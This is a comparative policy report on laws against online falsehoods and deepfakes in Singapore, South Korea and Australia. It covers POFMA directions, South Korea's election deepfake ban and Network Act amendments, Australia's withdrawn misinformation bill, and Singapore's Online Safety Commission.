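Singapore has twice blocked East Asia Forum, an academic policy site based in Australia, after issuing it correction directions. The first block came in September 2023, and the second on 24 January 2025, two days after a direction about an article on the new prime minister, Lawrence Wong. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) had sent three reminders before the second block and promised to lift it if the site complied.

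People in Singapore can face prosecution instead. According to the POFMA Office's *Woman to be charged with an offence* (2026), Kokila Annamalai, who campaigns against the death penalty, posted on Facebook and X in October 2024 that the government schedules and stays executions arbitrarily and that the state does not bear the burden of proving a drug trafficking charge. The activist group she works with made the same statements and complied with its correction direction. She neither complied with hers nor challenged it in court, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Anti-death penalty activist faces Pofma Office probe for defying correction order*.

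In *I Defy*, Annamalai argued that her posts contained opinions about the legal process and no false facts, so the order was beyond the minister's powers. Her argument is stronger for the claim that officials act "arbitrarily", which is partly a matter of judgment, than for the claim about who bears the burden of proof, which is a legal question with an answer.

Prosecutors charged Kokila Annamalai in April 2026, more than 18 months after the correction direction. She was the second person charged under POFMA, according to Mothership's *S'pore activist Kokila Annamalai to be charged for allegedly failing to comply* (2026). Her trial in October was the first for defying a correction direction, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026). People can appeal a direction under the Act on the ground that their statement is true, but the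 offence of non-compliance refers only to a "reasonable excuse", so it is uncertain how far a criminal court would examine whether her posts were true.

### The record to July 2026

The government has used POFMA steadily. Ministers dealt with 38 cases between the start of 2020 and March 2023, 21 of them about Covid-19. The other 54 cases date from late 2019 or from the three and a quarter years after March 2023, so the end of the pandemic did not reduce the Act's use.

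A few publishers have received a large share of the correction directions. The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages had received 25 by April 2026, roughly one in six of all issued. The declarations for 16 of the 27 declared locations had expired by July.

The POFMA Office's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* describes correction directions as the primary tools and reserves stop communication and disabling directions for more serious cases. As the zeros in the table show, no minister has used POFMA in nearly seven years to order a poster to take down a statement or a platform to hide one. This supports the government's argument that the Act adds information and does not censor.

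Ministers have never used POFMA to directly order the removal of an individual post, but they have issued eight orders cutting off a whole site or page, five for access blocking and three for access disabling. One block ended in September 2023 and another in June 2026.

This pattern follows partly from how the instruments work. If a foreign site refuses to add a correction notice, there is no reason to expect it to obey an order to delete the article, so a stop communication direction would achieve little. If the post is on a platform, a notice is usually enough for the government. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of account restriction directions, which Parliament created to deal with fake accounts and bots. No minister had used one by July 2026, even though AI-generated channels had been publishing false stories about Singapore for months.

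The POFMA Office's figures also count only orders. The office does not publish in the same document how many people saw a notice, opened the link to the government's version or changed their minds, and it does not separate synthetic media from other falsehoods.

### The AI videos about the prime minister

In January 2026, YouTube accounts published many AI-generated videos with invented stories about Singapore's foreign policy and domestic politics. One, dated 17 January, described Lawrence Wong's resignation as "a foregone conclusion". Fadli Fawzi, an opposition member of Parliament, asked why the government had not issued a correction direction.

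In its reply of 5 March, MDDI said that people living in Singapore would see that the storylines were made up. The press had already reported a government statement about the videos, and YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts that the government knew of, for breaking the company's own rules on misinformation and spam. The ministry conceded that similar videos and accounts had since reappeared.

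The government could still have ordered YouTube to tell everyone in Singapore who had watched the videos that the stories were false. POFMA allows a direction after the material is no longer online, and YouTube was on the 2019 list of services that a minister can order to notify past viewers. Such an order would have been sensible, since YouTube's removals did nothing for people who had already watched and believed a video.

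The claim that the videos were obviously false is the weakest reason. If every viewer could tell they were false, the videos might not have contained statements of fact, because the test is what a reasonable person would take as fact. The ministry did not make that argument. Some of Renae Cheng's relatives did not realise that the TikTok videos of her were fake, and people who know Singapore politics well are poor judges of what others will believe.

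In May, Sylvia Lim, another opposition member, asked whether the government tests such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are too obviously fabricated to need a direction. She also asked how much public confusion would trigger action under OCHA, the 2023 law on online crime. MDDI did not say whether the government runs such tests and gave no threshold. It confirmed that POFMA covers falsehoods in deepfake videos and said officials weigh a range of factors in each case. For people less able to tell fact from falsehood, it pointed to public education, including workshops on generative AI for seniors.

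The ministry's approach relies heavily on officials' intuition. Showing a sample of the videos to older viewers and asking what they believed would have cost little and answered Lim's question.

### Why correction notices suit named publishers

A correction direction relies on the publisher having something to lose. Singapore can block MalaysiaNow's site, and its police can reach Annamalai. Obeid was out of reach, but he had reason to keep his accounts, so Meta and X could attach a notice to his posts where his followers would see it. An anonymous channel can ignore the direction, lose its account and open another. Its viewers probably came through YouTube's recommendations, so there may be no regular audience to correct.

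The volume of material is also a difficulty, because each direction must identify the false statement in sufficient detail and explain why it is false. An operator with a video generator can produce new stories faster than officials can refute them.

The Act's extra duties for listed platforms cover only "identical copies" of the material. The duties of a person who receives a correction direction extend to "substantially similar" statements, but an anonymous operator is unlikely to comply. If the same false story reappears with a different synthetic voice and different pictures, it is probably not an identical copy, so the minister would need to issue a new direction.

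Declaring the channels would be slow, because each one must first have carried three statements that are subject to directions, and its owner could replace it before it qualified. If the operators want advertising income, the ban on earning money from a declared location would hurt them more than a notice would.

The account restriction direction looks like a better match, since it targets the account rather than each video and can last indefinitely. YouTube was also on the 2019 list for it. But the minister must first determine that a bot controls the account or that the account misrepresents who holds it to mislead people. A channel with an invented brand name that does not pretend to be any particular person may meet neither condition if a human uploads the videos. The minister can consider suspicious activity patterns, when the account was created and whether its registration details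 match its supposed country, which would help against careless operators.

A general correction direction spares the government from finding every copy of a false statement, because newspapers, broadcasters and platforms carry the facts to everyone. But it also spreads the false story to people who had never heard it. In January, the government responded to a rumour about the prime minister's resignation in much the same way, but with a statement to the press instead of a legal order.

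## Bans on election deepfakes and South Korea's 2026 law on false information

Many viewers may have seen and believed a false statement by the time a minister in Singapore orders a correction, and during an election campaign a correction that arrives a week late may be useless. South Korea therefore bans realistic AI-made campaign material for the 90 days before a vote, whether or not the content is true. Since July 2026, a broader law has also made false information more costly for people who earn money from it and required large platforms to handle complaints.

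### From labels to a ban

In South Korea's presidential election of early 2022, the conservative People Power Party campaigned with "AI Yoon Suk Yeol", an avatar of its candidate that gave cheeky answers to questions. The videos were popular with voters in their twenties and thirties. In the local elections that June, some of the party's candidates used an avatar of Yoon in fake videos that seemed to show him endorsing them. The National Election Commission (NEC) could do little because the election law had no penalty for this, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

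A parliamentary committee that considered the problem in November 2023 at first leaned towards allowing labelled AI-made material. Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member who later became leader of the People Power Party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse. The committee then switched to a complete ban. Parliament passed it that December, and it took effect on 29 January 2024.

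The committee looked at a Californian law with a 60-day limit, but took the ban's 90-day length from an existing Korean rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own work before an election. That length therefore has little to do with how long people take to debunk a deepfake.

### What the ban covers

Starting 90 days before election day, Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act bans campaigning with AI-made "virtual sounds, images, or videos that are difficult to distinguish from reality" (translation in Open Net Korea's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions*, 2025). The ban applies to everyone, including ordinary voters, and covers every step from making a deepfake to reposting it. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (about US$6,800 to US$34,000). For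 the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

The National Election Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook for campaigners, explains how officials interpret this definition. A picture that someone edits by hand does not count as a deepfake under this rule unless they also use the image editor's AI features. The ban also excludes text, even if a chatbot wrote it and someone posts it as a screenshot.

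The commission reads "difficult to distinguish from reality" broadly. It does not consider whether a viewer who is careful or knows the background could tell the item was fake. A cartoon character that speaks with a candidate's real voice can qualify if people could mistake the scene as a whole for a real event. In April 2025, the commission and the Korea Internet Self-Governance Organization (KISO), an industry body, told web portals that content would break the law if there was even a slight possibility of misunderstanding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

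In January 2026, Singapore's government took nearly the opposite view, arguing that residents would recognise the stories in AI videos about its prime minister as invented. The Korean approach protects viewers who know little about politics, but it also forbids a lot of material that would mislead hardly anyone.

Before the 90 days begin, people may use realistic AI material to support or attack a candidate if they label it as AI-generated. They can post it online or send it by text message. Once the period starts, the label is no defence, and a campaign has to take down the labelled videos it had legally posted.

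Even with a label, a deepfake that makes a false claim about a candidate can at any time amount to the older offence of publishing false facts. The penalty is heavier if the label is missing.

Some uses of deepfakes remain legal during the 90 days because officials do not regard them as campaigning. Sitting lawmakers may use deepfakes to report on their work, and parties may use them in ordinary party activities and the permitted parts of their primaries. But if a supporter makes a similar video about a lawmaker's work, the commission treats it as campaigning. The exemption for lawmakers' reports favours incumbents, since challengers have no work in office to report.

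Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025 to strike down the ban. It argued that the ban covers true statements and videos whose subjects consented, and that the offence of publishing false facts already covered the harmful cases. That offence is difficult for the NEC to apply because officials must first establish that a claim is false. Under the ban, they only have to decide whether a post is realistic, AI-made and meant to influence the vote, which is much quicker when hundreds of new posts appear each day in the last weeks of a campaign.

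### Deletion requests and criminal cases

The NEC enforces the ban mostly by asking platforms to delete posts. The table shows its requests alongside the number of people police referred to prosecutors for illegal campaigning with deepfakes. The deletion figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*, and the police figures come from Choi (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*.

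| Election | Deepfake posts the NEC asked platforms to delete | People investigated | People referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General election, April 2024 | 388 | Not given | Not given |
| Presidential election, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local elections, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations* gives the count for 2026, which stops a week before the vote. The NEC had made 8,832 requests by 20 May, so it was adding about 210 a day. At that pace, the final total would have been close to 12,000.

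Video generators had improved a great deal by 2025, but the NEC was also looking harder, so the rise from 388 requests to more than 10,000 does not necessarily mean that there were 27 times as many deepfakes. Since December 2025, a team of 440 people at the NEC has worked on false information and defamation. The NEC also uses a detection program called Aegis because officials can no longer recognise many fakes by eye. Officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that they have trouble finding material in closed spaces such as KakaoTalk group chats, so the count leaves out an unknown amount of private sharing.

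Very few requests lead to a criminal case. By 20 May 2026 the NEC had filed two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings, about one formal step for every 250 requests. The police total of 87 suspects is higher, probably because the police also act on reports from others and continued working after the vote.

The limitation period for offences in the local elections ended on 3 December 2026, so prosecutors can generally no longer bring new charges over them. The police referred 30% of their deepfake suspects, close to the 32% for all election suspects. In the 2025 presidential election they referred only 12% of deepfake suspects. Park Myoung-ho, a political scientist at Dongguk University, expected standards to become clearer only as cases and court rulings build up over several elections.

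### Which complaint came first

On 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, the NEC filed the first criminal complaint over an election deepfake, against three YouTube channel operators. Some Korean reports give other dates, but Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* cites the commission's press release of that day, and the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025) records a complaint against three people at the same time.

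The NEC's accusations against the three mainly concerned 35 postings of images that showed the candidates Lee Jae-myung and Kim Moon-soo in prison uniforms in jail cells, and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. Reasonably informed voters knew that neither man was in prison, but the commission interprets the ban as applying anyway. Unlike laws that protect a victim, the Korean ban also covers the newsreaders, even if they resemble no real person.

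*Deepfakes, real votes* gives the later date. In February 2026 Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become mayor of Nam District in Ulsan, posted a fake news report that *TIME* magazine had chosen him to lead the district. AI had produced the newsreader's face and voice. The NEC filed a complaint on 9 February, which the newspaper described as the first report to the police under the deepfake provisions, and Park withdrew two weeks later.

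OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) probably explains the confusion, since it describes the February case as the first police report against a candidate. Park posted his video before the 90-day ban began on 5 March, and the commission accused him of spreading false information, so his case did not test the ban.

A third case described as the first dates from December 2025, when the election commission in the city of Andong fined two people 5 million won each for ignoring the labelling rule. *안동시선관위, AI 활용 지자체장 찬양 노래 만든 제작자에 과태료 500만원 부과* (Lee, 2025) reports that one of them had used AI to make a song praising the head of a local government and played it to voters in public, and the other had forwarded it to a group chat. The commission also reported the songmaker to the police for campaigning too early. MLex's *First enforcement of election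 law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described the fines as the first enforcement of the law, but the complaint against the YouTubers came almost seven months earlier.

The song in the Andong case flattered its subject, whereas people usually fear that election deepfakes will forge a scandal. The person who forwarded the song had not made it. NEC officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that people often ask them why they interfere with fans' posts.

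### Posts that stayed online

A deletion request helps only if the platform acts on it before the vote. The NEC detected 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds across four elections between 2022 and 2025, according to data obtained by Jung Heeyong, a People Power Party lawmaker. According to Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight*, 11,105 of them were still online, some after almost four years.

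Platforms therefore removed about 96% of the posts, which is better than the headline suggests. Most of the cases concerned illegal publication of opinion polls, and only 10,898 of the posts were deepfakes. The newspaper does not break down the posts left online by type, so the share of deepfakes that stayed up could be higher or lower than about 4%.

Nearly nine in ten of the posts still online were on Facebook, Instagram, X or YouTube. Korean services took an average of 3.5 days to delete a post, and foreign ones took 13.6 days. South Korea's official campaign for the 2026 local elections lasted 13 days, so a post that went up on a foreign platform on the first day and took the average time to delete would have stayed online until after the campaign ended.

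People can challenge a deletion request in court, but a ruling can take years. In April 2020, Daejeon's election commission told the operator of a women's online community to delete three items under a rule against disparaging people. The case did not involve deepfakes. The operator lost in the high court, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025) and sent the case back, more than five and a half years after the request.

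### Singapore's shorter and narrower ban

Singapore passed its own ban, the Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act, in October 2024. The ban applies from the day the president issues the writ of election until the polls close. In the 2025 general election, it was in force for less than three weeks, from 15 April to 3 May.

The Singapore ban covers online election advertising with digitally generated or altered content that shows a candidate saying or doing something that the candidate did not say or do. The content must also be realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it. The ban applies whether the fake flatters or harms the candidate, as South Korea's does, but it also covers fakes made without AI, which South Korea's does not.

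The Korean ban and Singapore's 2024 Act differ mainly in whom they protect. A video in which an AI newsreader falsely announces a candidate's arrest breaks the Korean ban because the newsreader looks real. The same video would probably be legal under Singapore's Act if it did not show the candidate doing anything, and the government would have to use POFMA instead.

The Returning Officer, who runs the election, can order the poster, a social media company or an internet access provider to remove the material or block access to it in Singapore. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million. Anyone else faces a fine of up to S$1,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

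A candidate can ask the Returning Officer to act, but must declare that the material misrepresents them. This requirement is sensible because deepfakes are hard to judge quickly, and the person shown is often the only one who knows whether a recording is genuine. A candidate could use the procedure to suppress a real but embarrassing clip, so a false declaration has serious consequences. It can void the candidate's election, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Laws alone not enough to combat deepfakes and misinformation, says minister* (2025).

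Singapore's 2025 election did not test the ban much. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said afterwards that the country had largely avoided a spike in malicious deepfakes and that most AI-made content in the campaign was light-hearted. She credited social media users for quickly flagging suspicious posts. The campaign also lasted only nine days, which left less time for fakes to spread than in South Korea.

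Shortly after nomination day on 23 April, observers found more than 20 fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram that posted misleading or hostile claims about parties and candidates. Many reportedly used AI-generated pictures to pass as Singaporeans. The ban covers only depictions of candidates, so it did not apply to these pictures of invented voters. Teo's ministry said it was monitoring the accounts for signs of foreign interference.

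The authorities did use an older election rule in that campaign that forbids foreigners from publishing online election advertising. IMDA ordered Meta to block users in Singapore from seeing Facebook posts by Malaysian politicians.

### Australia's rules on false election claims

Australia had no equivalent ban at its federal election in May 2025. Federal election law forbids misleading people about how to cast a vote, for example by giving the wrong date or the wrong way to mark the ballot paper. It does not forbid lies about a candidate, so a deepfake of a party leader announcing an unpopular tax could be legal unless it broke another law, such as defamation law.

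South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory go further. Since 1985, it has been an offence in South Australia to publish an election advertisement with a factual claim that is inaccurate and materially misleading, and a similar rule took effect in the Capital Territory in 2021. The electoral commissioner can ask for the advertisement to be withdrawn and corrected. These rules apply whatever technology was used, so they cover a false leaflet as well as a deepfake, but not a truthful AI-made video. The commissioner has to work out what is true during a campaign, which officials enforcing the Korean ban don't have to do.

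### What counts as false or manipulated information

Unlike the election ban, South Korea's Network Act applies all year and to any subject. Amendments promulgated on 6 January 2026 prohibit distributing "false or manipulated information" online. They took effect on 7 July, the day the government announced the detailed rules.

KISO defines the new category as false or manipulated information that infringes someone's personal or property rights or the public interest. The person who distributes it must know that it is false or manipulated and intend to cause harm or gain an unfair benefit. KISO excludes opinions, satire and parody, according to JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information*.

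This test is much harder to meet than the one for an election deepfake, which requires no proof that the content was false or that its maker meant harm. It is also harder to meet than POFMA's, which does not depend on the poster's state of mind.

The requirement of knowledge often gives people who share a deepfake a better defence than its maker, because they can argue that they thought the video was real and the maker hardly can. If the original account is anonymous, the people who shared the video may be the only ones a victim can find.

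### Who can owe five times the loss

A court can award a victim up to five times the proven loss. This higher award is aimed at people who post as a business. According to the law firm Shin & Kim (2026), the person must have published at least three other items in the three months before the post and earned income from them, for instance through advertising. They must also have at least 100,000 subscribers or followers, or have averaged at least 100,000 views a month over the same period.

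If a gossip channel with 150,000 subscribers knowingly posts a fake video that costs a restaurant owner 20 million won, the owner could claim up to 100 million won. A new channel, or one that earns nothing, would be liable only under the ordinary rules on damages.

These thresholds suit established YouTubers, who have an income and can usually be identified. They are poorly suited to operators who open a new account each time a platform closes the old one, as the makers of the AI videos about Singapore's prime minister appear to have done. A harasser with small accounts and no evident income from them, like the one who targeted Renae Cheng, would not meet the thresholds either.

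The victim must also know whom to sue. Under the amended rules, a victim can request a user's details to apply for dispute mediation. A service that, without good reason, ignores a decision requiring it to hand them over can be fined 3 million won the first time and 10 million won from the third time on. These fines are too small to matter to a company the size of Google or Meta.

Journalists have objected that powerful people could use the threat of fivefold damages against them. To address this, the Act requires courts to publicise the dismissal when a public figure sues to suppress scrutiny. Public figures include election candidates, senior officials, party leaders, heads of media companies and the people who control the largest business groups. They can still sue, however, and bad publicity for the plaintiff does little for a reporter who has already paid for a defence.

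### Repeating what a court has ruled false

The media regulator, the Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC), can impose a separate penalty of up to 1 billion won (about US$660,000) on people who post as a business, earn income from their posts and distribute material at least twice after a court has ruled against that material. The ruling must no longer be open to appeal.

This condition protects speakers well, because the regulator cannot decide for itself that something is false. It also makes the penalty slow, since a defendant who appeals can keep a case open for years. A fake video about a company or a celebrity does most of its harm in the first few days. The penalty is more useful against long-lived falsehoods, such as a conspiracy theory that a channel repeats for months because it earns money.

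### Duties on large platforms

The new duties apply to services that let users communicate or share information with each other and that averaged at least 1 million daily users in the last three months of the previous year. JURIST lists YouTube, Instagram and X among them. The government had expected 15 companies to qualify, nine of them foreign, but the number should be lower because it later excluded search engines and shopping services, according to BKL's *Partial Amendment to the Enforcement Decree of the Network Act* (2026).

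These companies must let users report illegal or false information, adopt their own rules for dealing with it and publish a report on their work at least every six months. They may also sign agreements with fact-checking organisations that meet international standards of neutrality and transparency.

Anyone who reports a post must give their name and contact details, the post's address, the reasons for the complaint and supporting evidence. This should discourage mass complaints from automated accounts, but it also means that anyone who complains about an anonymous post gives up more privacy than its author.

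The platform is the first to decide whether a post is false or manipulated. The definition is difficult to apply because a moderator can sometimes tell that a video is synthetic but has little evidence of what an anonymous poster knew or intended. Moderators who require that evidence will reject many valid complaints, while those who infer bad intent from the fact that a video is fake will remove posts that the law does not prohibit.

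KISO published guidelines for this work on 19 June 2026, and its members, including Naver and Kakao, were expected to adopt them first. Under the guidelines, moderators should consider whether a post's core message is true and whether its appearance is meant to mislead, and should not act on small errors. They can delete a post, block access to it or restrict the account. They can also send hard cases to a new KISO committee and refuse repeated, automated or malicious complaints, as Digital Today reported.

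The guidelines exclude messaging apps, email and direct messages because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications. They therefore cover a deepfake posted on a public Naver board but not the same file sent in a private KakaoTalk conversation. The election ban has no such exception. In Andong, the person who forwarded the AI song to a group chat received the same fine as the person who made it.

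Excluding private conversations is reasonable, because platforms could apply the rules there only by reading people's messages or relying on someone in the chat to report violations. But the NEC already struggles to find deepfakes in closed chats, and if the rules for public posts work, some people who share fakes will move to private ones.

### Enforcement since July 2026

The platform duties became law on 7 July without a grace period. But BKL, another law firm, expected the KMCC to take about three months to identify and designate the companies concerned, so serious enforcement would start around October. The regulator still had to publish its method for calculating penalties and the standards for fact-checkers.

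The first evidence of how the Act works is likely to come from the platforms' reports on complaints and removals. These are due at least every six months, so it may take until early 2027 or later before all the designated companies have published their first figures. The fivefold damages depend on victims suing, and the penalty for repeat offenders cannot apply until a lawsuit has ended in a final judgment and the loser has repeated the falsehood at least twice. A lack of large awards or penalties in the Act's first year would therefore be weak evidence of whether it deters anyone.

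### The bill that Australia withdrew

Australia considered a general law on false information two years before South Korea's took effect, but its obligations would have fallen almost entirely on platforms. The government introduced the Combatting Misinformation and Disinformation Bill in September 2024. It would have required platforms to assess the risks of misinformation on their services, publish their policies for dealing with it and keep records for the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the media regulator.

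The bill defined misinformation as content that is reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm, such as to an election or public health. This could include innocent mistakes. Such content counted as disinformation if there were grounds to suspect an intention to deceive, or if it involved inauthentic behaviour such as coordinated fake accounts. The bill excluded private messages, professional news, parody and satire.

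ACMA could have approved industry-written codes and, if these failed, imposed its own standards, with penalties of up to 5% of a company's global turnover. It could not have ordered a platform to remove an individual post by a genuine user. Ordinary users faced no fines or damages under the bill, whereas under the Korean Act a YouTuber can be ordered to pay damages of five times the harm they caused.

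The House of Representatives passed the bill on 7 November 2024, but the government had no majority in the Senate. The conservative opposition objected that platforms would remove lawful opinions to avoid the penalties. The Greens also opposed the bill, arguing that it left too much to the technology companies and would not stop the deliberate mass distribution of falsehoods. Several independent senators were against it too. On 24 November the communications minister, Michelle Rowland, announced that the government would not proceed with the bill because it could not pass the Senate.

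The withdrawal left Australia with the industry's voluntary code on misinformation, which has no legal penalties. DIGI, the industry group behind the code, had already removed X as a signatory in November 2023, after a complaint that users had no way to report election misinformation to the company.

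## Removal of abusive images on a victim's complaint in Singapore and Australia

Australia gave up its general bill on false information, but its regulator, eSafety, has been able to order the removal of intimate images since 2018. Burton, Minihan and Nicholas, in *Regulating image-based abuse*, describe eSafety as the first government agency with a scheme dedicated to removing such images. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information cited eSafety as a precedent in *New Agency for Online Safety and Assurance*. In both countries a victim can complain to a public official, who can order a platform to take down an image without going to court first.

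Suppose a man runs a colleague's holiday photograph through a nudify app and posts the realistic, unlabelled result on Instagram, in a Telegram group and on a pornographic site abroad. The colleague, a Singapore citizen, hears about it from a friend that evening.

### Reporting to the OSC

Because the image is intimate, the colleague can go straight to the OSC, without the 24-hour wait that applies to harassment and stalking. So can victims of image-based child abuse and doxxing (publishing someone's identity details to harm them). She can report for free on the OSC's website by describing what happened and supplying web addresses, screenshots or the images themselves, according to *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026), by Singapore's Ministry of Law.

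The bill in the Singapore Government Gazette restricts who may report an abusive image. The victim must be a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with a connection to Singapore that regulations recognise. A parent or guardian can report for a victim under 18. Anyone else, including a friend who finds the image or a government agency, needs the victim's written permission.

Lying in a report is an offence punishable by a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both. If someone keeps filing frivolous reports, the Commissioner can refuse to consider their reports for up to three years, and they cannot appeal.

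### Reason to suspect

The Commissioner needs only "reason to suspect" that the harm took place to give an order. Under the bill, the report alone can provide that reason, without an investigation first. A realistic nude, a web address and the colleague's statement that she never consented should be enough.

This threshold makes sense for nude images. Strangers can save and repost an image for as long as it stays up, whereas one that the OSC hides by mistake can be restored, and hardly anyone is harmed much by the delay. But the same threshold applies to harassment, which includes "insulting" posts. A mistaken order against such a post could hide a tenant's justified complaint about a landlord when other tenants need to read it.

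The Commissioner may weigh the degree of harm, the number of people affected, the risk of repetition, the reasonableness of the conduct and the public interest, but the bill makes none of these a condition for acting, so much depends on who holds the post. The first Commissioner, Francis Ng, is a government lawyer and former deputy chief prosecutor, according to *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Law. The minister can give him general or special directions on how to use his powers, so he does not have a judge's independence.

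### What the Commissioner can order

Parliament passed the bill on 5 November 2025, and the president signed it on 25 November as Act No. 23 of 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill*). The government brought most of the Act into force through a notification of 24 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act Commencement Notification*).

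The bill has eleven kinds of direction, and MinLaw's launch annex lists nine of them as available. The other two give the victim a right of reply. The Commissioner can use them only against false statements, statements that harm someone's reputation and calls for disproportionate retaliation, and the provisions covering these three harms had not taken effect when the OSC opened.

| Direction | Who can receive it | What it requires | Available from 29 June 2026 |
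|---|---|---|---|
| Stop communication | Poster, administrator | Remove the item, or close the group or page, for people in Singapore | Yes |
| Stop communication (class of material) | Poster, administrator | Remove everything that matches an identifier, such as a username or a term | Yes |
| Restraining | Poster, administrator | Do not repeat the conduct, or do not run a space that permits it | Yes |
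| Access disabling | Any online service | Hide the item, group or page from users in Singapore | Yes |
| Access disabling (class of material) | Six named services | Hide everything that matches an identifier | Yes |
| Right of reply (user) | Poster, administrator | Publish the victim's reply | No |
| Right of reply (online service) | Any online service | Show the victim's reply to people who open the post | No |
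| Labelling | Administrator | Display a notice about past orders for up to 18 months | Yes |
| Account restriction (administrator) | Administrator | Shut a Singapore account out of the group or page | Yes |
| Account restriction (online service) | Any online service | Cut an account off from users in Singapore, or disable a Singapore account | Yes |
| Engagement reduction | Six named services | Reduce how many users in Singapore see or react to a class of material, for up to three months | Yes |

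The six named services are those already under Singapore's online safety code: HardwareZone and five foreign platforms, including Instagram. The Commissioner can make Instagram hide the nude and every identical copy, including copies that users upload later. Telegram is not on the list, so the Commissioner can make it hide the post or the whole group but cannot make it look for copies elsewhere. The same applies to the pornographic site. If a member reposts the image in another Telegram group, the colleague has to find it and the OSC has to issue a new direction.

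The Telegram group's administrator may be a better target, because a stop communication direction can also cover material that is similar but not identical. On Instagram, a cropped or mirrored copy may not count as identical. The Commissioner could avoid this problem with an order against a class of material, defined for example by the colleague's name, but such an order would also hide a post congratulating her on a promotion. Under the bill, this alone does not make the order invalid.

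A poster who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to 12 months in prison, or both, and a further S$2,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. The fines for companies are 25 times as high. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they did everything reasonably practicable to comply. A pending appeal or a duty of confidentiality is not a defence.

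The Commissioner can publish the names of those who fail to comply, and can then turn to internet access providers and app stores. Prosecutors deciding whether to charge someone may also consider remedial steps that the Commissioner has specified. Such steps would suit a student who made a nude image of a classmate better than a criminal record would.

### Notices with a fixed deadline

The Commissioner sets the deadline for each direction. A victim can also send an "online harm notice" to the service without going through the OSC. Twelve services must respond to these notices within set times: six hours if an image exposes someone's genital or anal region or a woman's breasts, 24 hours for other intimate images and for child abuse images, and 48 hours for other harms.

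The twelve are the OSC's six plus Threads, WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Reddit and Google Maps Reviews. Telegram therefore has six hours to act on the nude image after the colleague sends a notice about it, although the Commissioner cannot order it to search for copies. If Telegram misses the deadline, the colleague has to sue, and Telegram can still argue that it was not reasonable to act in time.

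A court that upholds a claim over intimate images must award at least S$5,000 for each image, even if the victim cannot prove a loss. The minimum for ten images is S$50,000, which would hurt most people who post them but not a large platform. Few people will go to court over one missed deadline, so the duty to meet deadlines probably matters most to companies that expect many claims.

### Reconsideration and appeal

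The colleague, the recipient of a direction, and a poster whose content a platform has hidden can each ask the Commissioner to reconsider a decision, including a refusal to act. They have 14 days to ask, and there is no fee.

Anyone still dissatisfied has another 14 days to appeal, for S$200, to a six-person panel appointed by the digital development minister. Leslie Chew, a law school dean and former judge, chairs the panel. The other members are another law dean, two media researchers, a psychiatrist and a psychologist. At least three members hear each appeal. They can gather new evidence and replace the Commissioner's direction with their own. The bill allows a further appeal only against a direction that they have issued or changed.

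A direction normally stays in force during this process, so a poster who wins may wait weeks for the post to be restored. The delay does little harm if the post is a photograph, but a post about current events may no longer interest anyone by then.

### The OSC's first months

An official study found that, before the OSC existed, platforms took five days or more to deal with complaints. The study covered the same five foreign platforms, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New online harms support centre to operate from 2026*. Josephine Teo, the minister, gave the example of an 18-year-old whose face someone had put on another person's nude body. In a 2024 MDDI survey, eight in ten people who had reported harmful content to the largest services had problems with the process.

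The OSC received around 200 reports in its first month and more than 500 in its first two months. Doxxing was the most common complaint, according to Sardar, and harassment was also frequent.

These figures do not show how many reports involved deepfakes, and a breakdown by category would not either, because intimate image abuse covers both real and generated pictures. At least one case involved AI sextortion, meaning blackmail with sexual images. Ng discussed the case, which had stayed with him, in an interview with Zachariah (2026), *500+ reports in 2 months*.

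The OSC can refer a report to the platform or give a formal, binding direction. A platform that receives a referral decides what to do under its own rules, and commits no offence if it does nothing. *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases* (Koh, 2026) describes what seems to be an example of each. In one case, after someone posted the phone numbers and photographs of two children, the OSC worked with the platform, which removed the posts and suspended the accounts. In the other, the OSC gave a takedown direction to a pornographic website carrying an intimate recording of a victim who had not consented, and the site removed the video.

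The site complied even though operators of such sites have little business in Singapore to lose, which is a good sign for the colleague. But one site's compliance is weak evidence about whether others will comply.

The resolution rate of more than 90% for referred reports probably mainly reflects the cooperative method. It does not show how many of the 500 reports the OSC referred, how long the platforms took, or whether "resolved" always means the material was removed.

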